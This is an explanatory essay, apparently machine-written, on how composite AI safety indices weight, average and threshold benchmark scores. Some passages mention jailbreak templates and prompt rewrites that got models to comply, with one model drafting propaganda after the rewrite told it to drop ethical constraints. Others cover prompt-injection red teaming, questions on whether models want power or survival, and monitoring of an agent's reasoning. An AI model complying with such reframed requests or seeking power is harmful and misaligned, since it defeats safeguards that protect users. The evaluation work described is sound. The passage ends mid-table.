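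Unlike Gemini's average, Mistral's average of 0.67 includes its BBQ score, although that score of 0.14 is also far worse than guessing, which suggests a similar fault. Without BBQ, Mistral would average about 0.81, roughly level with DeepSeek and GLM. If Gemini's zero were included, Gemini would be only just ahead of Mistral. Mistral's last place on HELM Safety therefore depends on one doubtful result, although it also came last on the other three composite scores.

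### Sampling error

Even a complete and correct set of results depends on which questions happened to be in the test. A different set of equally good questions would have produced slightly different scores. For a score that is a proportion *p* of *n* items, the usual 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model fails 50 of 100 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 9.8 percentage points. The interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

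This formula breaks down near the ends of the scale. A model that passed all 100 items would get a margin of zero, as if another 100 questions could not possibly catch it out. The Wilson interval, which Pal uses, works better there:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, one of the five HELM tests, consists of 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as violence. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Qwen all scored 1.00, which gives a Wilson interval of 96% to 100%. Mistral scored 0.91, with an interval of 84% to 95%. These intervals are approximate because the test gives partial credit for some replies, which probably makes the true intervals a little narrower.

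The other HELM tests are larger. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, *XSTest* and *Anthropic Red Team* pages list 400, 450 and 995 items, and BBQ has 999. If a model scored 0.90 on all five tests, the margin would be 5.9 points on the 100-item test and 1.9 points on each of the two largest. The smallest test would then account for about 60% of the sampling variance in the average, even though all five tests are weighted equally.

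Averaging reduces the error. If each of the six CAIS components were a test of 100 independent items with scores near 50%, the index would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and the difference between two models would have a margin of about 5.7. Three of the six gaps between neighbouring models in the rescaled table are less than 5.7 raw points: GPT and Grok, GLM and Gemini, and Gemini and DeepSeek.

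The real margins will be different, partly because the tests vary in size. The miscalibration score comes from 2,500 questions and MASK has 1,500 examples, but Machiavelli uses only 30 games and TextQuests only 25. All the models also face the same questions, so comparing them item by item would usually give a smaller margin for the difference between two models. That requires results for each item, which HELM Safety publishes.

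Because of sampling error, a scaled score can be less precise than it looks. In Pal's composite, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100 and DeepSeek-V3 about 91. The jailbreak templates worked on about 38 of 400 requests for Gemini and 48 of 400 for DeepSeek. The intervals for those rates, 6.9% to 12.7% and 9.2% to 15.6%, overlap considerably.

More questions would narrow the intervals but wouldn't correct scoring mistakes. Pal rechecked about 80 replies per model by hand and measured agreement with the automated judge on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score was 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model that the templates broke most often. The judge was therefore least reliable for the most vulnerable models, and a confidence interval based only on the number of questions doesn't account for that error.

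## How much each test counts

A test's nominal weight is its multiplier in the index formula, and its effective weight is how much it moves the final score. The CAIS index gives each of its six tests a nominal weight of one sixth, but their effective weights differ because models' scores vary more on some tests than on others. In May 2026, virology scores ranged from 42 to 100 and Machiavelli scores only from 52 to 66, so the Machiavelli test couldn't do much to separate the models.

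*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) uses the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, each with a weight of one third. If the three scores are unrelated but publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the ratings, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper gives 1.6% each, apparently a slip, since the shares of unrelated components must add up to 100%.) If the dean rescales all three scores to the same variance, their influence can still differ. For example, if good teachers also tend to be good administrators, with a correlation of 0.7, teaching scores alone would predict 66% of the variance in the ratings, and publication scores alone 23%.

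The usual formula for the effective weight of test *i*, with nominal weight *w*ᵢ and score *x*ᵢ, is

Effective weight = covariance(*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, index) / variance(index)

The tests' effective weights add up to 100%, but individual weights can be negative, so Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure they call the main effect. A test's main effect is the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if every model had the same score on that test. When the relationship between the test and the index is a straight line, the main effect equals their squared correlation. Main effects overlap, so they don't add up to 100%.

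The table applies both measures to the seven models with results on all six CAIS tests. The main effects assume straight-line relationships.

| Test | Standard deviation | Nominal weight | Effective weight | Effective weight using z-scores | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, not refused | 24.6 | 17% | 30% | 19% | 61% |
| Agent Red Teaming | 19.9 | 17% | 23% | 17% | 59% |
| Exam miscalibration | 15.3 | 17% | 22% | 24% | 90% |
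| MASK | 18.5 | 17% | 19% | 15% | 44% |
| Machiavelli | 4.2 | 17% | 4% | 19% | 44% |
| TextQuests Harm | 6.8 | 17% | 1% | 6% | 2% |

The virology questions have about seven times the effective weight of Machiavelli. The virology questions and Agent Red Teaming together have a third of the nominal weight but more than half of the effective weight, so the Risk Index mainly measures safeguards. The three propensity tests (MASK, Machiavelli and TextQuests) have half of the nominal weight but about a quarter of the effective weight.

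Miscalibration has the largest main effect by far. Ranking the seven models on overconfidence alone would reproduce the order of the index, except that GLM would drop from fourth to sixth. But taking the test out leaves the order unchanged, so this doesn't show that overconfidence determines the index. Badly calibrated models also tended to do badly on most of the other tests. With only seven models, all these figures are rough.

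The nominal and effective weights of an index's components often differ. An earlier version of the paper, *Ratings and rankings* (2011), examines six well-known indices. The 2009 Human Development Index gave income per person three times the weight of school enrolment, but rich countries also tend to have high enrolment, and the two were about equally influential. In a 2008 ranking of universities, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but less than 10% of the influence. The researchers also looked for weights that would give every component its stated importance, but for four of the five indices they tried, no set of positive weights would do so.

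Such a gap is a fault if the weights are meant to reflect each test's importance. But the OECD notes that weights in an average are trade-offs rather than measures of importance. They set how many points on one test offset a point on another. If the leading models are about equally deceptive, deception should have little effect on their ranking, and that is no reason to give it more weight. This reasoning assumes that a point means about as much danger on every test, and there is no evidence that it does.

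### Changing the weights in the May 2026 table

Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 7.5 points. Before dividing by six, the difference was 44.9 points, made up as follows:

41.7 (virology) + 13.8 (miscalibration) + 3.6 (TextQuests) − 7.2 (MASK) − 4.0 (Machiavelli) − 3.0 (Agent Red Teaming) = 44.9

Nearly all of Claude's lead comes from refusing more of the hazardous virology questions, as the differences on the other five tests almost cancel out. Without virology and miscalibration, GPT leads on the remaining four tests, averaging about 32 to Claude's 34.6 (lower is better). But the weights have to change a lot to put GPT first overall. If virology and miscalibration are weighted equally and the other four tests share the rest equally, the combined weight of virology and miscalibration has to fall from a third to less than about 9%.

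GPT's second place is less secure. Without virology, GPT averages 33.9 on the other five tests and Grok 4.3 averages 47.7. On virology, GPT scores 84.0 and Grok 43.9. If virology gets a weight of *w* and the other tests share the rest equally, the two models draw level when

84.0*w* + 33.9(1 − *w*) = 43.9*w* + 47.7(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* ≈ 0.26. Grok is therefore second whenever virology counts for more than about 26%, as it probably would for someone worried mainly about pandemics. Below about 3.5%, Grok falls behind GLM into fourth place. Claude comes first whatever weight virology gets.

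Three of the 21 pairwise comparisons among the seven models don't depend on the weights. GPT scored better than DeepSeek on all six tests, so no set of positive weights could put DeepSeek ahead, and Grok and Gemini both beat Mistral on every test. The other 18 comparisons could in theory go either way, but some would reverse only with weights that are hard to defend. For example, Mistral would move out of last place only if TextQuests had about 65% of the weight, with the rest split equally among the other five tests.

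### Weights hidden in averages of averages

EuroSafeAI averages the tests within each of its four categories and then averages the categories, so a test in a category with *n* tests has a weight of 1/(4*n*). The table leaves out the diagnostic tests, such as WMDP, that don't count towards the grade. The effective weights come from the worst-case scores of the nine developers.

| Category | Graded tests | Nominal weight of each test | Nominal weight of the category | Effective weight of the category |
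|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 2 | 1/8 | 25% | 34% |
| Cyber offence | 3 | 1/12 | 25% | 30% |
| Loss of control | 1 | 1/4 | 25% | 22% |
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | 1/44 | 25% | 14% |

The only graded test of loss of control is a set of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power, resources or survival. It counts more than any other test in the index, and eleven times as much as PersuSafety, the test of unethical persuasion. But a model's answers about its own wishes are weak evidence of how it would act.

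Giving all 17 tests the same weight would also be a problem, because manipulation would make up 65% of the index simply by having the most tests. An index can weight both tests and categories equally only if every category has the same number of tests. Weighting the categories equally seems better here, since the four risks come from the EU's Code of Practice, while the number of tests in each reflects what Emmerson and colleagues judged to be the clearest evidence available.

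The choice of weights makes little difference to the ranking. A plain average of the 17 tests puts Z.ai ahead of xAI, 53.1 to 50.6, whereas the published version puts xAI ahead of Z.ai, 59.6 to 59.3. The other seven developers keep their places.

Equal nominal weights don't give the categories equal effective weights either. The developers' scores span 76 points on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but only 33 on manipulation. The manipulation range is narrower partly because its eleven tests often rank the developers' safety differently, so averaging them brings the scores closer together.

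### Counting the same thing twice

If two tests measure the same thing, an average counts it twice. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found a clear case in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six capability tests for 4,576 models. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro dropped the leading model to fourth and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places.

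To estimate how many separate things a set of tests measures, Sha and Zhao break the variation between models into independent directions and compare the variance *v* in each direction:

Effective dimensions = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + …)² / (*v*₁² + *v*₂² + …)

Six unrelated tests with equal variance would score 6, and six copies of one test would score 1. The leaderboard scored 1.7.

The same formula gives about 2.2 for the CAIS tests, which is nearly as bad, but partly because there are only seven models. With so few, some tests will agree by chance, and even six unrelated tests would score only about 3.2 by Sha and Zhao's baseline. No two CAIS tests are close to duplicates. The highest correlation is 0.77, between miscalibration and Machiavelli, and it falls to about 0.2 without Mistral, which did worst on both.

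EuroSafeAI's two sets of human-rights scenarios are clearer duplicates. One is based on the Universal Declaration and the other on the European Convention, and their scores have a correlation of 0.96 across the nine developers. Merging them would cut xAI's overall lead over Z.ai from 0.3 points to 0.1 but wouldn't change the order. Duplication is a bigger problem when an index has few components, as in Pal's composite, where two of the four have a correlation of 0.996.

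A high correlation between two tests doesn't always justify giving them less weight. The OECD's example is an e-business index that includes the share of companies using the internet and the share with a website. The two had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but they arguably measure different stages of adopting the technology. Similarly, refusing to help with viruses and refusing to help with cyberattacks may be correlated because cautious developers train their models to do both. An index of catastrophic risk should still count both in full, because a failure in either one could cause a disaster.

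In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) judge how similar tests are from written descriptions of them instead of from their scores. That would suit an index like the one from CAIS, which covers too few models to estimate correlations well. A test's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its total similarity to all the tests, including itself, so two identical tests each get half the usual weight.

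In a collection of 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations, adding copies of existing benchmarks moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights, compared with 0.63 places under the new weighting method. The new method made the rankings more stable but no more accurate, since both methods were about equally good at predicting results on benchmarks left out of the calculation.

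Giving similar tests less weight can make an index worse when results are missing. If a model has results for only some of a group of similar tests, that group counts for less of its score than intended, so Lin and Lin recalculate the weights for each model from the tests it has. The CAIS table's weights already differ between models. Qwen has only five results, so each counts for a fifth of its score instead of a sixth.

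### Choosing the weights

Most composite indices use equal weights, and these have more going for them than simplicity. A publisher that always uses them can't adjust the weights to suit a favoured company. Sha and Zhao also prove that for two standardised tests with a correlation of *ρ*, equal weights give the best compromise. The average then has the same correlation with each test:

√((1 + *ρ*) / 2)

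Any other positive weights would make the average represent one of the two tests less well. But even with the best weights, the average can represent both tests poorly. MASK and TextQuests had a correlation of about −0.49 among the seven models in May, so their average would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with each.

According to the OECD, equal weights can also hide a lack of knowledge about how the components relate to what is being measured. They are a sensible default when nobody has reason to think one component matters more than another, but there is reason to think hazardous virology matters more than overconfidence in an exam.

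Statistical methods calculate the weights from the test scores, which avoids arguments about values and can make results more stable. One such method, CRITIC, gives more weight to tests whose scores vary widely and have low correlations with other tests' scores. The *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks rather than models, found that adding random noise to the scores generally changed its rankings less with CRITIC than with equal weights.

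On the CAIS scores, after min-max scaling, CRITIC would give the most weight to TextQuests (22%) and the least to miscalibration (9%). Principal component analysis, a more common method, gives more weight to tests whose scores correlate with each other, so on standardised scores it would weight miscalibration most and TextQuests least. Both methods are mathematically sound, but neither uses information about harm, so neither can show which test matters more for catastrophic risk.

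A third statistical approach, called "benefit of the doubt", scores each participant with weights that favour it. This is a good way to avoid complaints about unfair weights when comparing countries with different priorities. In a safety index, it would be too lenient on developers. If they could choose weights freely, every developer could give its worst result a weight of zero, and Claude, GPT and Grok could each come first.

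Experts can take harm into account when they weight the tests. In one common method, each expert divides 100 points among the components. The OECD considers this workable for up to about 10 or 12 components, so a panel could weight the six CAIS tests or EuroSafeAI's four categories but would struggle with all 17 EuroSafeAI tests. Experts may disagree sharply about AI risk, but publishing each expert's weights would show readers how much they disagree.

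The Future of Life Institute also relies on experts, but less openly. Its reviewers grade companies in six domains and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The CAIS scores are one of nine indicators in the domain on current harms, and readers can't work out how much they influenced a company's grade.

The most principled option is to weight each test by the expected harm from one more point on it. Gross domestic product adds up very different goods and services in a similar way, by valuing them at their relative prices. If a point on the virology test added ten times as much expected harm as a point of miscalibration, it would get ten times the weight. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for AI, and no fixed weight will be right if the harm per point changes along the scale. But an expert panel could at least try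 to estimate expected harm instead of rating importance in the abstract, and even rough estimates would be easier to defend than equal weights.

### Giving a range of ranks

Since no set of weights is clearly right, the makers of an index should run a sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the ranking depends on the weights. The OECD recommends varying every debatable choice, including which components to use, how to scale them and how to fill in missing data, and publishing a range for each rank.

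The table does this for the choice and weighting of the CAIS tests. It covers the seven models with complete results and 27 alternative versions of the index: six that double the weight of one test, six that drop one test and 15 that drop two.

| Model | Rank with equal weights | Doubling any one test | Dropping any one test | Dropping any two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
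| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 1–5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 | 4 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 5–6 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Mistral-large-2512 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Claude comes first in 24 of the 27 versions, and Mistral is always last. Grok's rank as third safest depends heavily on which tests are included, and it can place anywhere from first to fifth. It comes first if the index drops both Agent Red Teaming and MASK, its two weakest tests relative to the other models, and fifth if the index drops both virology and TextQuests, its two strongest.

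Some rankings are much less sensitive to how the scores are combined. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools for financial tasks, ranks 13 models by their average on nine measures. Giving three of the measures half the total weight, or replacing the average with the median, left the top seven models in the same order and swapped only eighth and ninth place.

Trying many random sets of weights shows how much a ranking depends on the weights more fully than trying a handful of alternatives. Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The model in first place changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. When they kept the weights close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of trials. The leaderboard has thousands of models, many with scores close to the leader's, so these percentages would probably be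 lower for an index that covers only eight.

The width of a range of ranks depends on which alternatives the analyst tries, so the range isn't a confidence interval. The ranges in the table also leave out sampling error and the choice of scaling method, and changing the scaling method alone can put GPT ahead of Claude. Reweighting the existing tests can't show what would happen if the index added a test for something it doesn't yet measure, such as cheating on tasks. Sha and Zhao found that the choice of tests affected the leaderboard's ranking more than the choice of weights did.

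## Averages, worst cases and thresholds

In a plain average, a low score can offset a high one, which statisticians call compensation. Grok 4.3 scored 3.9 on TextQuests Harm and 90.1 on Agent Red Teaming. These scores average 47.0, so the CAIS index treats them the same as two scores of 47.

In an average, a good score on one test can offset a bad score on another, and this can decide which of two models looks safer. Grok did 14.3 points worse than GLM 5.1 on Agent Red Teaming but 18.1 points better on TextQuests Harm, so Grok has the better average across the two tests. Someone choosing an agent to handle a company's email would probably still prefer GLM, since the agent will face prompt injections rather than text adventures.

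### When one score should make up for another

If a single failure could be catastrophic, it seems wrong to let good results elsewhere cancel it out. But averaging isn't always a mistake even then. Suppose one model has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe through cyberattacks and no chance of causing one in any other way, while a second model has a 1% chance through each of six independent routes. The second model's chance of causing at least one catastrophe is

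1 − (1 − 0.01)⁶ ≈ 5.9%

The two models are almost equally dangerous, and each model's six probabilities average 1%. An average works well when the components are small probabilities of equally bad outcomes.

The CAIS scores aren't probabilities of catastrophe, and nobody knows how to convert them. Two models with the same average can differ in danger, depending on how harm rises along the scale. For example, a model with one perfect safeguard and one useless one averages 50, as does a model with two safeguards that each fail half the time. If a safeguard that fails half the time protects little better than one that always fails, the first model is safer. If harm instead rises steeply only near the top of the scale, the first model is more dangerous.

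Averages are also less noisy than single scores. Using the worst score adds a bias, because the worst score is often the one most inflated by chance. If a model's true score is 50 on all six tests and each result has a standard error of 5 points, its worst result will be about 56 on average. With 20 tests it would be about 59, so a worst-score rule makes a model look more dangerous the more tests it takes.

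Finally, an average uses every score. If only the worst score counted, Claude Opus 4.7 could answer another 13% of the hazardous virology questions and keep the same rating, because its worst score comes from Machiavelli. The index would therefore give its developer no reason to care about the change.

### Other rules for the May 2026 scores

The table compares the plain average with four alternatives for the seven models with complete results. A root mean square squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root, which gives high scores more influence. A maximum keeps only the worst score. A geometric mean multiplies the six scores together and takes the sixth root. The last column is the geometric mean of the safety scores (100 minus each risk score), so it is the only column where higher is safer.

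| Model | Average | Root mean square | Maximum | Geometric mean of risk | Geometric mean of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 31.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 48.2 | 84.0 | 35.0 | 51.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 53.4 | 90.1 | 34.5 | 44.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 61.6 | 98.4 | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 62.5 | 99.5 | 51.7 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.2 | 66.1 | 100.0 | 53.8 | 0 |
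| Mistral-large-2512 | 69.3 | 74.1 | 100.0 | 61.7 | 0 |

Claude comes first under every rule, and Mistral comes last or ties for last. The choice of rule changes which model comes second and how far apart the models are.

The maximum depends almost entirely on the virology questions, which give the worst score for six of the eight models, including Qwen with 99.5. It barely separates the bottom five. It also works only if a point means the same on every test, because it compares scores across tests to find the worst one. With the min-max scaling from earlier, Claude's worst test becomes TextQuests instead of Machiavelli, and GLM overtakes Grok, 97.2 to 98.4. That rescaling didn't change the order under the plain average.

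A geometric mean of the risk scores moves Grok just ahead of GPT, because it responds to proportional changes. Halving any one score multiplies the result by the sixth root of a half, or about 0.89. If Grok's TextQuests score fell from 3.9 to 1.95, its geometric mean would drop from 34.5 to 30.8 and it would take first place from Claude, but its plain average would fall by only 0.3 points. A model that refused every virology question would get a perfect 0 overall, even if every attack on it in Agent Red Teaming succeeded. An index of catastrophic risk should not let a low score on one test cancel out a high score on another.

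Applying the same formula to safety scores has the opposite effect, and one very bad result pulls the whole score down. If each risk score were an independent probability of failure, multiplying the safety scores would give the probability of no failures, which is about 6.7% for Claude, 1.8% for GPT and 0.7% for Grok.

But the formula is extremely sensitive near zero. DeepSeek and Mistral score 0 because they refused none of the virology questions. Refusing 0.5% of them, as Gemini did, may have meant refusing a single question, but it would have raised DeepSeek's overall score to 18.8. Refusing an extra 0.5% of the questions would raise GPT's score by only 0.3.

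Of these alternatives, the root mean square seems the best compromise. It gives extreme scores more weight, keeps the original order and has no sudden jumps, although no evidence about harm shows that squaring is the right formula. Publishing each model's worst score next to its average would be simpler and probably more helpful to readers.

### EuroSafeAI's worst-case scores

EuroSafeAI applies a worst-case rule at a lower level, to different versions of the same question. As Emmerson and colleagues describe, the pipeline takes each of its 1,188 items through three stages:

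- **Original wording.** The model answers the item as published. This result serves only as a reference.
- **Rewordings.** The model answers a paraphrase, a version in a more formal or more casual style, and a version that presents the item differently, for example by asking how one would do something. In a fourth variation, a follow-up message asks the model to reconsider its answer.
- **Simulated deployment.** Another AI model, Hermes 4 70B, invents a product in which the request could come up. It writes the product's instructions, supporting documents and a version of the request that fits the setting.

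Each item therefore has five scored versions. The average setting uses all of them, while the worst-case setting keeps the lowest score *s* for each item and averages those over all *N* items in a test:

Worst-case score = (1 / *N*) × Σ min(*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄, *s*₅)

The version of a request can change a model's answer. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, refused a plain request to help produce propaganda against feminist movements but agreed when the pipeline presented it as a communications system at a political consultancy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because more than the setting changed. The invented product instructions also told Llama to work without ethical constraints, even though the pipeline tells Hermes not to include rules about conduct.

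The table shows the results for all 18 models. Higher scores are safer.

| Model | Original wording | Rewordings | Simulated deployment | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 83.8 | 83.0 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 68.5 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 65.9 |
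| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 61.9 |
| GLM 5 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 82.9 | 61.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 77.3 | 78.3 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.5 | 75.2 | 72.3 | 73.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.4 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |
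| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.9 | 70.4 | 58.2 | 64.3 | 33.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6 | 65.7 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 32.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 | 38.9 | 48.0 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Switching from the average to the worst case lowers the scores by 14.8 points (Claude Sonnet 5) to 36.6 points (Llama 3.1 8B), but no model moves more than two places in the ranking.

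Rewording a request changed no model's average score by more than 3.5 points. The simulated deployments had larger effects. All the Claude and GPT-5.6 models behaved more safely in them than on the reworded requests, while the DeepSeek, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models did at least 12 points worse.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average 72.4, but Gemma's worst-case score is better by more than 14 points. This is partly because the average gives the one simulated deployment as much weight as the four rewordings together. If all five versions had equal weight, Gemma would average about 76 and Llama about 72.5.

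The rest of the gap comes from how consistently the models fail. If a model always failed on the same items, its worst-case score would be close to its average. If its failures fell at random across the versions, its worst-case score would be about 20 for Llama and 25 for Gemma. Gemma's score of 50.3 is twice its random figure, so its failures mostly cluster on particular items. Llama's 35.8 is closer to its random figure, which suggests that rewording a refused request is more likely to work on Llama than on Gemma.

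The average is a better guide to what happens when someone asks once. The worst case is closer to what a persistent attacker could get, although five versions of a request written in advance are a poor substitute for a person who learns from each refusal.

### Errors in the worst-case scores

A worst-case rule magnifies scoring mistakes. If a judge wrongly failed 3% of safe replies at random, the average would fall by about 3 points. But with five versions per item, a worst-case rule would wrongly fail about 14% of the items on which a model was always safe.

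The pipeline scores replies using fixed answers or rules where a benchmark provides them. Otherwise, two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, score the replies independently. Emmerson and colleagues compared the judges' scores with those of two people using Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 between the two AI judges, 0.82 between the two people, 0.79 between Claude and the people, and 0.78 between GPT and the people.

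These are good results, but the human raters scored only 95 replies, including 15 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and five on loss of control. On manipulation, the AI judges agreed with each other more (0.84) than either did with the human raters (0.66 and 0.71), so they may be applying a similar standard that differs from the one people use. The two judges also come from the companies whose models lead the ranking, which could bias the scores.

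A bigger problem is that rewriting an item can change what it tests. In a blind audit, a person compared 96 items rewritten by Hermes with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. The rewrites were paraphrases, changes of style and simulated deployments. For manipulation, only half of the paraphrases and half of the changes of style passed, compared with all eight simulated deployments.

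A success rate of 83% per version sounds reassuring, but each item has three versions written by Hermes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three kept the original harm is

0.813 × 0.813 × 0.875 ≈ 0.58

About four in ten items would then include at least one version that tests something else. An altered version that is harder to handle safely can lower a worst-case score, while an easier one has little effect. The worst-case scores therefore probably make the models look less safe than they are, though the audit is too small to show by how much.

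EuroSafeAI's worst-case setting still averages across items, tests and categories, so good scores can offset bad ones at each level. Using each developer's worst category instead would change the order only slightly, with Z.ai passing xAI and Alibaba passing Google. But harmful manipulation is the worst category for seven of the nine developers, so the index would become largely a ranking on manipulation. That category has some of the least convincing tests, which would limit how reliable the index could be.

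### OpenAI's scorecard

Another option is to rate each risk separately instead of adding them together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The levels described what someone could do with the model. In the last category, for example, Low meant that the model was about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and High meant that it could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a known threat.

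OpenAI planned to rate each model twice in every category, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if every rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop a model further only if every one of those ratings was High or lower. OpenAI explained that abilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate, so it would be safer to act when any one of them reached a dangerous level.

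This rule can reverse the ranking that an average gives. If Low counts as 1, Medium as 2, High as 3 and Critical as 4, a model rated High for cybersecurity and Low in the other three categories averages 1.5, while a model rated Medium in all four averages 2. The first model looks safer on average, but OpenAI's rule would have blocked its release and allowed the second.

The framework's sample scorecard had no overall rating, but OpenAI gave some models one. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the company's advisers recommended rating that model Medium overall before safeguards, based on ratings of Medium in three categories and Low in cybersecurity. This fits a rule in which the highest category sets the overall level, but a rounded average would also have given Medium. The restrictions on release are clearer evidence that OpenAI went by the highest category.

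OpenAI replaced the scorecard in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced two documents for each model: a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report on how well its protections work. The new version kept only the High and Critical levels. It dropped persuasion from the tracked categories, leaving biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

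OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk before a model at the High level is released, and requires them during development too for a model at the Critical level. The old rule required a rating of Medium or lower after safeguards. The new rule is more flexible, but it is harder for outsiders to check, since they could at least see whether a rating met the old one.

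### What happened when a model reached Critical

The revised framework had its first major test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had only reached High. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of risky actions whenever it worked as an agent.

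An average would have been much less useful here. If Astra had moved up one level in cybersecurity and stayed where it was in the other two categories, its average would have risen by a third of a level. The threshold led OpenAI to take specific action on the risk that had changed, before it was certain that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as its first at that level and the most capable it has broadly deployed. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the release came with stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring. Whether the release was reasonable therefore depends on how good those safeguards are, which the rating doesn't measure.

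Thresholds can also change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In 2023, the first condition covered "all software projects", a higher bar than many critical systems, so Critical ratings from different years may not mean quite the same thing.

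With any threshold, a small difference in the score or the limit can also change the result. Grok 4.3 would have exceeded a limit of 90 on Agent Red Teaming by a tenth of a point, while all seven models tested would have stayed within a limit of 91. OpenAI's levels are less arbitrary because they describe abilities that would matter in the real world. But judging whether a model has such an ability takes more interpretation than reading a score, and OpenAI is judging its own product.

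Thresholds for separate risks are common among the leading American developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes how the group's members choose which extreme risks to cover and where to set the thresholds. Coverage is much patchier across the industry. For the risk of AI speeding up its own development, the Future of Life Institute found assessments from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta but none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. An outside index like CAIS's can at least include models whose developers publish no assessments.

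### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, rated 18 models from many developers. It rated each risk separately against two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the researchers consider intolerable. To place the lines, they considered how a model's abilities, the people or systems posing the threat, and the setting in which the model runs could combine to cause serious harm.

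Models below the yellow line are in the green zone and suitable for routine use with continued monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled release. Crossing a red line means suspending development, release or both until the risk falls. Good results on other risks can't move a model out of the red zone.

The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers five of the seven risks. The table's figures on cyberattacks and persuasion come from AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, a summary on the project's website.

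| Risk | Zones, July 2025 | Results, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green | Best model scored 0.335 out of 1 on simulated attacks |
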